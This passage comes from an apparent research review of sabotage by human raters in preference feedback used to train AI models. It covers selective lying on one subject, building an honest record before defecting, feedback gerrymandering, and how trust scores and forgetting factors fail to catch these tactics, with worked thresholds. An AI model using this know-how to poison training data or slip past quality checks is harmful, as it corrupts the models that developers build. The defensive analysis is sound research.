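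When one rater always chose the opposite, TriTrust-PBRL came close to that ideal at sweeping an object into a target area, while PEBBLE failed to learn the task. On a door-opening task, TriTrust-PBRL kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's dropped sharply. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL beat the baselines but fell short of the ideal. Its advantage was smaller when the fourth rater chose at random. RIME did about as well as TriTrust-PBRL on the sweeping task for much of training, and all the methods performed similarly on the running task.

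Another experiment used five raters' comparisons to train a simulated figure to walk. The table shows the final reward for different pools of raters and numbers of comparisons. "Reversed" raters always chose the worse movement.

| Pool of raters | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 honest | 891 | 924 | 938 | 943 |
| 4 honest, 1 reversed | 660 | 574 | 948 | 954 |
| 3 honest, 2 reversed | 65 | 112 | 945 | 954 |
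| 2 honest, 2 random, 1 reversed | 197 | 197 | 829 | 66 |
| 2 honest, 3 reversed | 36 | 28 | 17 | 14 |

With an honest majority and at least 5,000 comparisons, the reversed raters did no visible harm. With 1,000 comparisons, two reversed raters were enough to ruin the result. More data did not always help. In the pool with two random raters, the reward fell from 829 to 66 when the number of comparisons doubled. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in the reward model can misdirect later data collection.

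These simulated adversaries are much easier to handle than a patient saboteur because they lie on every comparison. Their trust values soon turn negative, and their lies become useful information. A patient saboteur would earn positive trust first, and the method would then give the false choices close to full weight. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge the limitation of giving each rater a single trust value for all situations.

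### Results with human raters

RE-PO, a method for language models described by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimates the chance that each individual choice is correct. It combines the rater's reliability *η* with the probability *p* that the rater's chosen answer really is better, according to the language model in training:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

In log-odds, this is the rater's weight plus the model's, so the language model counts as one more voter. If the model gives the rater's choice a 10% chance of being right, the combined estimate is 14% for a rater with a reliability of 0.60, 50% for 0.90, and 92% for 0.99. Training moves the model's 10% towards the combined estimate, so the same suspicious choice pushes the model about 19 times as hard when it comes from the 0.99 rater as from the 0.60 rater. A high score is therefore valuable to a saboteur,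 because it outweighs the low probability that the model would give a false choice.

The method then sets each rater's reliability to the average of these estimates over all their choices, and repeats the process. In practice, it updates reliability gradually, with each batch of data counting for 10%. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the rater's true reliability if the language model's probabilities are already accurate. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong choices.

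The researchers tested RE-PO with individual scores for the 227 human raters in MultiPref, a public dataset. The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B from 36.7% to 41.1% and that of Mistral-7B from 28.8% to 31.8%. The gains were similar with a different AI judge.

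The paper's largest gain, 7.0 percentage points, comes from other datasets that don't identify the raters. There the researchers treated all the choices as coming from one virtual rater, so the gain must come from doubting individual choices. The MultiPref experiment doesn't include a version with one shared score for all 227 raters, so it's impossible to tell how much their individual scores contributed. The largest gain also depends on the initial reliability setting. Mistral-7B improved from 28.5% to 35.5% with a setting of 0.90, but reached only about 31% with 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55.

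*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the Dawid-Skene model itself in a method called RGPO. Each comparison has three possible true answers: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. A rater's score is their average accuracy across the three. RGPO discards the comparisons it infers to be ties and gives the rest more weight when reliable raters agree on them. By the paper's formula, a unanimous verdict counts about 1.7 times as much as a three-to-two split among equally reliable raters.

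The formula measures agreement only among the raters who expressed a preference, so if only one did, the result is perfect agreement regardless of that rater's score. A saboteur could exploit this, and in a dataset with one rater per comparison, this part of the method would offer no protection.

On MultiPref, RGPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate with DPO from 35.6% to 38.3%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Qwen2.5-7B gained about one percentage point on AlpacaEval 2 and lost about one on Arena-Hard. The largest length-corrected gain on MultiPref, from 73.1% to 80.1%, came from combining RGPO with another training method, SimPO. Huang and colleagues also report gains on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, but it does not identify raters. They used each answer's position in the list as a stand-in for a person, so those results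 provide little evidence about scoring individuals.

Some of RGPO's benefit may come from discarding contested comparisons. The share of ties in MultiPref rose from 12% under a simple vote to 29% under RGPO, which left about 7,400 comparisons for training instead of about 9,200. When the researchers removed the comparisons that raters said they were least confident about, the win rate was only 36.1%, which is evidence that RGPO does more than filter by confidence. A closer test would remove the same number of comparisons, choosing those with the most evenly split votes.

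The two methods also produce very different scores for the same 227 people. Cao and colleagues find most raters close to 1, with a tail of less reliable ones, while Huang and colleagues find an average of 0.646. The scores differ partly because RGPO allows ties and RE-PO starts by assuming that raters are highly reliable. A cut-off chosen for one method could therefore be useless for the other. Huang and colleagues trace the lowest scores, below 0.4, mainly to raters who had labelled very few items, so a cut-off at 0.4 would mostly remove newcomers.

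Neither experiment tested a rater who set out to do harm. Cao and colleagues added artificial errors to copies of a dataset and found that RE-PO tracked the error rates closely, but each simulated rater had a constant error rate within a test. The experiments show that these methods can help with careless or inconsistent raters, but not how they would respond to someone whose errors are rare, deliberate or made only later on.

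### Whether agreement scores punish honest dissent

All of these methods lower the score of someone who often disagrees with the estimated answer. If raters hold different values, this can remove a minority's influence. Suppose 70% of raters prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer brief ones, and that raters choose by length in half of the comparisons and all agree in the other half. The raters who prefer brief answers match the majority half the time, so their log-odds weight is zero. Their votes then don't count on any comparison, including those where their judgment is as good as anyone's.

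TriTrust-PBRL could be even worse for them. If length decided most of the comparisons, their trust scores would turn negative and the method would count their sincere choices as evidence for the opposite. Hosseini and colleagues note that people naturally want different things from language models, whereas differences in taste are rarely a concern in robotics. Their success with simulated robots is therefore a weak argument for reversing human raters' answers. Huang and colleagues say their estimated "true preference" is a statistical summary and need not be the only correct answer. Discarding inferred ties keeps some contested comparisons out of training, but raters' scores still depend on how well their answers match the summary.

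Ghafouri and colleagues score each rater's consistency with their own ratings, without comparing raters with each other. For each rater, they measured how widely ratings varied across prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's ratings. A low ratio suggests that the rater has a settled view of the theme. Someone who steadily rates privacy violations as harmless would pass the filter, however unpopular that view is. Filtering raters this way changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

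This answers part of the objection. A developer would understandably want less of some of the behaviour the researchers found. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. Demographic and political characteristics explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so there is no sign that the filter mainly removes one social group.

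However, filtering out the less consistent half of the raters makes the verdicts stricter, because the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, on a scale of 100. The measure itself may contribute to this difference, because prompts on the same theme can differ in severity, and a rater who distinguishes carefully between mild and serious cases will show more variation than one who rates them all as harmful. In simulated panels of five, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces better reward models.

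Showing a rater exactly the same item twice is a cleaner test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. This test would protect sincere dissenters better than a score based on agreement, but it would pass a saboteur who gives the same false answer both times.

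## Keeping a high score while lying on a few items

A trust score averages a rater's results over many items, so it doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or all concern one subject. Suppose a rater judges 1,000 preference comparisons, 50 of which are about one company's products. The rater deliberately gets those 50 wrong and the other 950 right. This rater scores 0.95, the same as an honest rater who makes 50 mistakes across many subjects.

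The log-odds rule gives both raters' votes the same high weight. That weight is right for the honest rater on every subject, but too low for the selective liar on most items. On the 50 items the selective liar lies about, their votes deserve no weight, and the platform would do better to believe the opposite.

Stricter admission requirements don't solve the problem. A platform that requires 70% accuracy lets a rater lie on up to 30% of the items, and even a 95% minimum would admit this rater. Gold questions also measure average accuracy. If 100 gold questions cover subjects in proportion to the ordinary work, about five will concern the company, and failing them lowers the rater's score by five percentage points. If none concern the company, the rater gets a perfect score. Checco, Bates and Demartini found in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding raters can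 also learn to recognise gold questions.

The Dawid-Skene model's confusion matrices don't solve this problem, because they sort errors by the true answer and not by subject. In a preference comparison the true answer is just "first" or "second", and the order on the screen is usually arbitrary. Someone who lies about one company will therefore be wrong about equally often for each answer, and the matrix will show an accuracy of 0.95 for both.

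### Random lies and chosen lies

Tahmasebian and colleagues compared how well eight methods of combining answers withstand hostile raters. They added simulated hostile raters to two real datasets, where they made up as much as 60% of the pool. The Product dataset has three answers for each of 8,315 items, from 176 people who judged whether pairs of descriptions referred to the same product. The PosSent dataset has 20 answers for each of 1,000 items, from 85 people who judged whether tweets about companies were positive. The real raters were right about 79% of the time in Product and 80% in PosSent.

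Majority voting was the simplest of the eight methods. Two variants, soft-penalty and hard-penalty voting, penalise raters who disagree with other raters. PM and KOS give each rater a single reliability number, while Dawid-Skene and a Bayesian relative, BCC, give each rater a confusion matrix. LAA-S is a small neural network that learns to infer the true answer from the pattern of all the raters' answers.

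In the first experiment, the hostile raters lied on every item. Dawid-Skene and LAA-S performed best overall. Dawid-Skene, BCC, KOS and PM all held up well against small numbers of liars, but their accuracy fell to zero once liars made up more than 40% to 50% of the pool. Around that point, these methods start to treat the liars as the good raters. Majority voting lost accuracy almost steadily as the number of liars grew.

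The researchers then added a disguise parameter, the probability that a hostile rater answers an item correctly. At 0.2, for example, one answer in five is right. Against majority voting, disguise only weakened the attack, since every correct answer was a vote for the right result. Against the methods that are better at recognising liars, a little disguise increased the harm and a lot reduced it. The most harmful level varied a good deal with the method and the dataset.

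A peak like this makes sense because Dawid-Skene can reverse the answers of someone who always lies, but not of someone who is right half the time. A rater who is right more often than that gives more true answers than false ones. The correct answers that protect the rater's score also improve the data, which limits the harm random lying can do.

A saboteur can avoid this limit by lying only on the items that matter to them and answering the rest correctly. In the next experiment, the hostile raters lied only on a chosen fifth of the items in the Product dataset, or a chosen tenth in PosSent. As more of them joined, accuracy over the whole dataset rose while accuracy on the chosen items fell. A developer watching only the overall figure would have thought the workforce was improving.

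The ranking of the methods also changed. Dawid-Skene and BCC, which had been strong against indiscriminate lying, lost the most accuracy on the chosen items. Tahmasebian and colleagues explain that these methods estimate a rater's reliability without distinguishing the chosen items from the others, so the rater's true answers make the false ones more credible.

For Product, the average honest rater has an accuracy of 0.79 and gets a log-odds weight of 1.32. A hostile rater who lies on a fifth of the items and is right on all the others has an accuracy of 0.80 and a weight of 1.39, so the liar counts for slightly more. Whenever a lie becomes the accepted label, Dawid-Skene counts it as correct, which increases the liar's advantage in weight. However, this calculation makes the saboteur unrealistically accurate, because a real one would also make honest mistakes on the other 80% of the items.

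When the saboteurs lied on enough items, their records got worse and Dawid-Skene and BCC could identify them. The problem is therefore greatest when a saboteur has a narrow goal. In Product, however, which had only three answers per item, the attack worked even when the hostile raters targeted a large share of the items.

### Why two other methods held up better

According to the paper's discussion, LAA-S and soft-penalty voting were the most resilient when hostile raters lied only on chosen items. But the paper's summary table ranks BCC second, while the discussion lists BCC among the most vulnerable methods, so the first-place result for LAA-S is safer to rely on than the second-place one.

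*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) introduces soft-penalty voting, which ignores every item on which all the raters agree. On a disputed item, each rater gets a penalty of 1 divided by the number of raters who gave that answer. If four raters choose the first response and one chooses the second, the four get 0.25 each and the fifth gets 1. A rater's final penalty is the average over the disputed items they judged, and the raters with the highest penalties are the suspects.

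A saboteur therefore gains nothing by agreeing with everyone on safe items. The table below applies the rule to the selective liar from the first example, with four honest raters judging the same 1,000 items. In the second row, each honest rater makes 75 mistakes, none of them on the 50 items about the company, and no two honest raters get the same item wrong.

| Honest raters' error rate | Liar's accuracy | Honest raters' accuracy | Liar's penalty | Honest raters' penalty |
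|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 7.5% | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

When honest raters never err, the accuracy score barely distinguishes a liar from them, but the penalty exposes the liar. When honest raters have an error rate of only 7.5%, the liar looks better than they do on both measures, because there are now 350 disputed items instead of 50 and the liar is on the winning side in 300 of them. Honest raters disagree much more often than this about preference comparisons, so soft penalties would probably not find a selective liar in that kind of data.

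They also disagreed more than this in the two datasets, so the penalties can't be the whole reason that soft-penalty voting did well. Tahmasebian and colleagues say it detects hostile raters when they form the majority on a disputed item, but this is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives members of a majority smaller penalties. The method may also have done well because it removes the least credible raters without giving the rest extra weight, so a good record on other items doesn't increase anyone's influence. Plain majority voting also gives no rater extra weight, yet it did worse, which suggests that the penalties contributed something.

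LAA-S has two parts. The first turns all the answers to an item into a guess at the true answer, and the second reconstructs the original answers from that guess. Training reduces the errors in the reconstruction. The method doesn't calculate a reliability score for each rater, so a selective liar has no single number to keep high. Tahmasebian and colleagues suggest that the network learns a more complicated form of reliability, but they don't show what it learns. LAA-S was resilient, but it was less accurate over the whole dataset than some other methods.

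Jagabathula and colleagues show that soft-penalty voting can penalize honest raters more than colluding ones. If three honest raters judge an item correctly and four colluders all give the wrong answer, each honest rater gets a penalty of 1/3 and each colluder gets 1/4. Repeated over many items, this would lead the platform to remove the honest raters.

They counter such groups with hard-penalty voting. On each disputed item, this method picks one rater from each side to take the full penalty, and it spreads these penalties as evenly as possible over the workforce. It then adds up each rater's penalties without averaging them, so people who enter many disputes stand out. This is a drawback for AI developers because the most productive honest raters enter many disputes too.

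Removing suspicious raters can still be worthwhile. On five real datasets, removing up to ten people improved the accuracy of several standard methods by 9.8% on average. But Jagabathula and colleagues also prove that colluders who know the honest raters' answers can make themselves indistinguishable from an equally large group of honest raters. On some items, methods that rely only on the answers can then do no better than guessing. To do better, a developer needs outside information, such as gold questions on the right subject.

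### What an attacker with full knowledge could do

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, studied a worst-case attack on the Dawid-Skene model. Their simulated attacker controlled several raters, knew how the platform combined answers and could see every honest rater's answers. The hostile raters agreed with the others on items where a lie was unlikely to succeed and lied mostly on the remaining items.

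When raters who lied on only a few items made up 5% of the pool, Dawid-Skene gave them high reliability estimates compared with the honest raters. Hostile raters who contradicted everyone got very low estimates, and those who answered at random got about 0.5. A platform that removed the raters with the lowest scores would have kept the most dangerous group.

The researchers measured harm by the share of items whose final answer changed. When 27% of raters were hostile, nearly half the answers changed in a dataset where the task was to tell genuine smiles from posed ones in photographs. The share was at most about 30% in the product data and 2% in the tweets, both of which Tahmasebian and colleagues also used. As Tahmasebian and colleagues point out, some of the changes may have corrected mistakes, so these figures don't directly measure lost accuracy.

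The tweets have 20 answers each, which probably explains much of their resistance. The number of answers can't explain the rest of the pattern, because the smiles have about eight each and the products only three. A likely reason is that genuine smiles are hard to recognise. If honest raters are already divided, a few false votes can change the result. Honest raters are also divided on many preference comparisons, so these may be closer to the smiles than to the tweets.

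The result depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker sees everyone's answers. Raters don't normally see each other's work, but Miao and colleagues justify the assumption by suggesting that someone might intercept the data on its way to the platform. They also tested attackers who could see the answers to only some of the items. The attack had less effect the less the attacker could see, though it still did more harm than contradicting everyone. Even these attackers saw every honest answer to the items they targeted. The figure of nearly half is therefore an upper estimate for a coordinated group with inside access, and we can infer little from it about one rater working alone.

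Attackers can still do some harm without full knowledge, however. In experiments by Tahmasebian and colleagues with few hostile raters, simply lying on the chosen items reduced accuracy on those items more than an attack that used everyone's answers. The researchers suspect the more elaborate attack lost some of its effect because it was designed to avoid detection.

### Steering a model with honest answers

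The extreme case is feedback gerrymandering, in which nobody lies and the collector, the person or organisation that assigns the work, steers a model only by choosing who judges which items. Liu and colleagues tested it on chatbot judgments and on ratings of how hazardous traffic looks in short videos. In the traffic test, each of 48 people rated 18 of 288 videos, with three people per video. The collector used people's earlier ratings to predict who would find which videos dangerous.

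When the collector wanted higher scores, the trained model rated new videos 3.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than models trained on assignments that ignored past ratings. When the collector wanted lower scores, the ratings fell by 3.5 points. The upward shift raised the share of videos that the model classed as highly hazardous by 12.5 percentage points, and the downward shift lowered it by 9.5. Everyone's workload stayed the same, and every rating was sincere.

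To find out what information made this possible, the researchers kept each person's record of unusually high and low ratings but shuffled which videos the ratings belonged to. The 7.0-point gap between the model steered upwards and the one steered downwards disappeared. Knowing that someone was strict in general didn't help the collector, because everyone had a fixed amount of work to do. The collector needed to know what each person was strict about, and a single trust score leaves that out too.

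Liu and colleagues did not study raters who choose their own tasks, but such raters could plausibly have a similar effect. A group with strong views on one subject could take most of the items about it and answer sincerely, so a test of honesty would not detect them. This could also happen by accident, because people may pick subjects they care about.

### Scoring raters by subject

The obvious response to selective lying is to give each rater a separate score for each subject. The rater in the first example would then have a score of zero on the company and a perfect score on everything else. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this while training language models to answer multiple-choice questions. The method treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess, and learns the proportions for each rater. When there are several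 tasks, it learns a separate reliability for each rater on each task.

In the hardest test, each of three simulated raters was right 90% of the time on one set of questions and 10% of the time on the other two. The largest model answered 61.4% of the test questions correctly, compared with 54.9% when training ignored who had given each label and 64.8% when all the labels were correct. These results don't show how much the separate scores added over a single score per rater. Unlike Dawid-Skene, the method also works when each item has only one label, which is useful because developers have often bought only one judgment per comparison.

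The method is hard to use against selective liars for two reasons. First, it works poorly on questions with only two possible answers, which is the usual form of a preference comparison. On one such dataset, it estimated a rater's reliability at only 0.28 when the true value was 0.9. Second, the researchers specified which set each question came from, whereas a developer doesn't know which subject a saboteur has chosen. A rater who lies on a tenth of the items in a category still scores 0.90 for the whole category. Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge that one score can hide differences within a single dataset. They propose letting reliability depend on the content of each question, but leave most of that to future work.

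Scoring raters separately on each subject also takes more gold questions. Suppose a platform has 1,000 raters and 20 subjects, and honest raters get 90% of gold questions right. If the platform investigates anyone who fails three out of three on a subject, it should expect about 20 false alarms. Requiring five failures out of five would nearly eliminate them, but each rater would need 100 gold questions. If the questions are less clear-cut and honest raters get only 70% right, even the five-failure rule would produce about 49 false alarms.

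Some flagged raters would be sincere dissenters. A person who holds a minority view on one political question and agrees with the majority on everything else will have the same record as a selective liar. Scoring raters by subject can help a developer find which subjects to check, but someone still has to decide whether the answers are dishonest. A collector could also use these records for feedback gerrymandering, so a developer should restrict who can use them to assign work.

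Other research tries to handle hostile raters who follow no fixed pattern. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* gives a way to estimate raters' error rates when almost half of them may collude and err more on some items than on others. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) assumes that hostile raters can't see honest raters' answers, and calculates that its method could in principle tolerate a hostile majority. In practice, the share it can tolerate depends on what additional information the platform has. Methods like these should make it harder for a group to inflate its scores by agreeing with itself. They don't fully solve the problem, because a rater whose error rate is correctly estimated at 5% could still be lying on every item about one subject.

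### More raters and random assignment

Buying more judgments per item works best when saboteurs are rare. If 5% of raters are hostile and the platform assigns items at random, hostile raters will form a majority on 0.7% of items with three raters and on 0.1% with five, which costs two-thirds more. If 30% are hostile, going from three raters to five only lowers the figure from 22% to 16%, and it takes 20 raters to get it below 2%. Saboteurs don't always need a majority, because honest raters sometimes make the same mistake.

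Trust scores can cancel most of the benefit of having several raters judge each item. With log-odds weights, one rater scored 0.95 outvotes two scored 0.70, so a single saboteur with a high score can decide an item with three raters. If 5% of raters are such saboteurs, 14% of items are at risk, compared with 0.7% under equal weights. Capping scores at 0.90 wouldn't prevent this; the cap would have to be below about 0.845. A developer who pays for redundancy as a defence against sabotage should therefore keep the weights fairly equal.

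Random assignment limits how many of the targeted items a saboteur can judge. Suppose 100 raters share the work equally, and three of them judge each of 500 comparisons about the company. A saboteur would judge about 15 of those comparisons under random assignment, but could judge all 500 if raters chose their own tasks. A platform that lets raters return unwanted tasks without penalty gives them some of that choice, so it would need to track which tasks each rater returns.

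Assigning items by a rule that ignores past ratings also limits the collector. When Liu and colleagues used such a rule for half of the assignments, keeping the number of ratings the same, the gap between the models steered up and down fell from 7.0 points to 2.8. With another type of image model, it fell from 9.0 to 3.5. A second rule, which fixed how many items from each category a person judged, reduced the gap for the traffic videos but not clearly for the chatbot judgments. How well this rule works seems to depend on whether the categories match the subjects people disagree about.

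The need for expertise is the main limit on random assignment. A developer who needs doctors to judge medical answers can only randomise among doctors, and small pools offer little protection. If five people are qualified for a subject and three of them judge each item, each of the five will see 60% of the items on average.

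## Building a record first and defecting later

A selective liar has some false answers on record from the start, but a patient saboteur can answer every item honestly for months before defecting, or starting to lie. The danger depends on when the saboteur defects and how many false answers they can give before their score falls far enough to stop them. Economists have studied the timing of defection since the 1980s, and computer scientists have devised attacks on trust scores, though most of this work concerns advisers and online sellers rather than feedback raters.

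### Why an enemy would tell the truth

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. A friend and an enemy would make the same promises, so an adviser becomes credible only by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. This gives an enemy a reason to provide it too. Sobel also describes when it is in the adviser's interest to "cash in on his reputation".

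An enemy who lies about something trivial gains little and may never be believed again. It makes more sense to tell the truth until the stakes are high enough to justify a lie. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in models of this behaviour, the enemy usually builds trust first and then exploits it, which destroys the trust. Their own model has a variant in which a spy avoids using secret information so that the target thinks the spy knows nothing and acts more openly.

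Armies have used this tactic. During the Second World War, the Germans gained control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept its radios transmitting to Moscow. At first they sent accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would still believe the network when their lies mattered most.

### When it pays to defect

Suppose a rater can gain *G* by answering falsely today, and that doing so carries a probability *q* of losing all future influence. Let *V* be the value to the rater of still having that influence tomorrow. The discount factor *δ*, a number below 1, allows for impatience and for the chance that the project ends anyway. An honest answer today is worth *δV*. A false one is worth *G* + (1 − *q*)*δV*. The false answer is therefore the better choice when

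$$G > q\,\delta V$$

If a lie is certain to end the rater's influence, *q* is 1 and the rule simplifies to defecting when the immediate gain exceeds the discounted value of keeping that influence.

Suppose a rater only wants money, and the job pays $100 a week more than the next best option. If the project has a 5% chance of ending each week, keeping the job is worth about $1,900. If cheating for a week saves $50 worth of effort and carries a 10% risk of dismissal, the expected loss is $190, so the rater stays honest. Cheating would be worthwhile only if the risk fell below about 2.6%.

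This deterrent fades as a project nears its end, because there is less future work to lose. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) solves a two-period model of advice by starting with the last period, when no adviser has any reason to protect a reputation. In the short data contracts that Lambert describes, raters who don't expect another contract therefore have the least fear of dismissal during the last batches, which matter most to the buyer.

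For a saboteur who wants one large effect, *V* means something different. Their influence is valuable only because they may get a good opportunity to misuse it, since honest weeks achieve nothing for them and even improve the model. Suppose each week brings an opportunity worth anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the saboteur can use only one. With a 5% weekly chance of losing access, the best plan is to take the first opportunity worth more than 0.72, which means acting in the fourth week on average. If the weekly chance is only 1%, the threshold rises to 0.87 and the saboteur will typically wait seven or eight weeks.

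The threat of dismissal doesn't deter a saboteur who wants nothing more from the job once the sabotage is done. Most real people would also want their wages, so the threat may deter someone who is only mildly hostile, but it won't deter someone whom another party is paying for the sabotage.

A developer can reduce *G* instead. Appen's default of discarding all of a failed rater's work does this, provided that the platform notices the lies before anyone trains a model on them. Capping the total harm one rater can do would have a similar effect, even if nobody noticed the lies. Moving raters between projects at short notice should also help, because a saboteur who may lose access at any time has to settle for a smaller opportunity. But these moves would also make each job less valuable to other raters, so those who cheat for pay would have less to lose if caught.

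### Whether suspicion deters saboteurs

One objection is that the tactic should fail if everyone expects enemies to lie when the stakes are high, because a clean record should count for less at that point. Economists in Paris tested this between 2007 and 2019 with 417 people, mostly students, who played a game based on Sobel's model.

In each of 20 rounds, a sender knew whether the right answer was 0 or 1 and sent a message to a receiver. The receiver chose a number between 0 and 1, trying to get close to the right answer, and then learned what it was. The fifth round counted five times as much as the others. In the main version, two senders out of ten were computers that always told the truth. The other eight were people who earned more the further the receiver was from the right answer. Receivers knew these proportions and that human senders lied about half the time, but didn't know what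 the senders were paid for.

If both sides had reasoned perfectly, about 14% of the human senders would have told the truth four times and then lied in the important round, but 28% did. These senders earned 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier. By the fifth round, a receiver was more likely to be facing a person using this tactic than a truthful computer. Yet receivers whose senders had clean records still followed the message closely, choosing a number about 0.29 away from it on average.

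Some receivers anticipated the betrayal. Of those whose senders had told the truth four times, 24% became more trusting for four rounds and then turned cautious in the fifth, while 57% kept becoming more trusting. The cautious receivers had higher expected earnings, at 695 points against 615. When the experimenters told receivers how senders earned their money, the tactic still gave senders an advantage in the first two games but no clear advantage in the next three. So receivers needed both knowledge of the motive and some experience of betrayal to defend against the tactic. AI developers may have neither, since no case of a patient saboteur among raters is on record.

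The game differs from rating work in that everyone knew which round was important, and the rules forced each human sender to lie in roughly half of the rounds. The most important difference is that most senders were hostile, so a clean record meant little. Perfect reasoners lie early in this game only for that reason. Under the game's payoffs, once about 78% of senders are honest, every hostile sender does best by waiting for the important round. If only five raters in 1,000 are hostile, nearly all clean records belong to honest people, so general suspicion gives a saboteur no reason to act early.

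### Lies that look like mistakes

In the Paris game, one lie was enough to expose a sender because the computers never erred, but honest raters do make mistakes. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to include honest mistakes, with insiders and market gurus as their examples. Even an honest insider is sometimes wrong, so the public can't be sure whether a bad tip was a lie. Opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

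Suppose a platform initially gives a rater a 1 in 200 chance of being a saboteur, and that a saboteur who has defected lies on half of the items. By a rough calculation, if honest raters are wrong 5% of the time, the platform needs to check about six answers on average before sabotage becomes as likely as honesty. If honest raters are wrong 30% of the time, which is closer to the disagreement found in preference comparisons, it needs to check about 60. A saboteur who lied less often would take many more checks to detect.

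Benabou and Laroque conclude that markets may need to restrict trading by insiders where truthfulness is hard to verify. This would remove the gain from lying when loss of reputation can't be relied on as a punishment.

Suspicion can also make honest people less useful. Morris describes an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision maker but might be mistaken for someone biased towards one option. Recommending that option lowers her reputation even if it turns out to be right. She may therefore advise against it even when she believes it is right, so that the decision maker will listen to her next time. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information.

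Similarly, if a developer announced that it was looking for raters who favour one company's products, honest raters would have a reason to mark those products down. Morris also finds benefits, because concern for reputation makes biased advisers behave better for a while and their past advice helps to identify them. Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of honest advice depends on the circumstances. A developer can avoid some of the loss by not telling raters which answers would look suspicious.

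### How slowly a long record falls

The beta reputation score, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002, is a common way to turn a record into a number. If a rater has given *r* right and *s* wrong answers, the score is

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The formula adds the same imaginary right and wrong answers as the simple Bayesian rule, so a newcomer starts at 0.5. After 1,000 right answers and no wrong ones, the score is 0.999. The rater would then have to give 111 wrong answers in a row to bring it below 0.9. After 10,000 right answers, the rater would have to give 1,111. A rater can therefore give about one false answer for every nine honest ones before the score falls below 0.9, and can leave all the false ones until the end.

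Only checked answers affect the score. If one item in ten is a gold question, as in the earlier Appen example, a rater would complete about 1,110 items while getting 111 gold questions wrong. At Toloka's minimum of 1%, the rater would complete about 11,100 items, but building such a record at that rate would have taken 100,000 honest items, which would take one person a very long time. A saboteur with a shorter record could give proportionally fewer false answers.

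A rater's voting weight falls faster than the score itself. Under the log-odds rule, one wrong answer after 1,000 right ones lowers the weight from 6.91 to 6.22. Ten wrong answers lower it to 4.51, while the score falls only from 0.999 to 0.989. A rater with a weight of 4.51 can still outvote five raters who each score 0.70. A platform that uses the score only as an admission threshold would keep admitting the rater until the 111th wrong answer.

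*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) reports that scores that treat old and recent behaviour alike are generally vulnerable to people who build an honest record and then exploit it. Researchers who study reputation systems call such people "traitors".

### What forgetting changes

The usual remedy is a forgetting factor. Before adding each new answer, the platform multiplies both *r* and *s* by a number slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.99, an answer loses about 63% of its weight after 100 more answers, and no run of right answers can raise *r* above 100. The table shows how many consecutive wrong answers it takes to bring the score below 0.9.

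| Right answers given first | No forgetting | Factor of 0.999 | Factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 67 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 105 | 10 |

A forgetting factor of 0.99 works very well for limiting the benefit of a long record, because a saboteur gains almost nothing from building one beyond the first few hundred answers.

However, forgetting reduces the weight of lies as quickly as that of honest work. After the ten wrong answers, about 85 right ones bring the score back to 0.95, and four are enough to lift it above 0.9. A rater with an otherwise perfect record could give one false answer in every 12 indefinitely without dropping below 0.9. Without forgetting, a rater with a long record could give one in ten. Forgetting therefore prevents a large burst of lies but only slightly reduces how often a rater can lie over the long run.

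Discounting older answers also makes the score less stable for honest raters. If 1,000 people are each right 95% of the time and the platform counts all of their last 1,000 answers equally, hardly any will score below 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, about eight of them will be below 0.9 at any given moment by chance, and many more will fall below it over a long project. A platform that dismisses anyone who falls below 0.9 will gradually lose good raters, so it would be cheaper to suspend them while someone looks at their work.

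Hoffman and colleagues describe a related trade-off between resisting people who alternate between good and bad behaviour and readmitting those who have misbehaved before. In their example, an honest machine on a computer network can look unreliable because of a temporary connection fault. Raters can also look unreliable for a time because of illness or a badly explained task, and a system that makes trust harder to regain penalises them more.

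A platform can keep two trust scores for each rater, one based on the last 100 answers and one on the full record. The short-term score would catch a burst of bad answers, while the full record would expose a rater whose short-term score repeatedly dropped and recovered. Keeping both takes almost no computation, but each additional score produces its own false alarms.

### Attacks that reputation researchers have named

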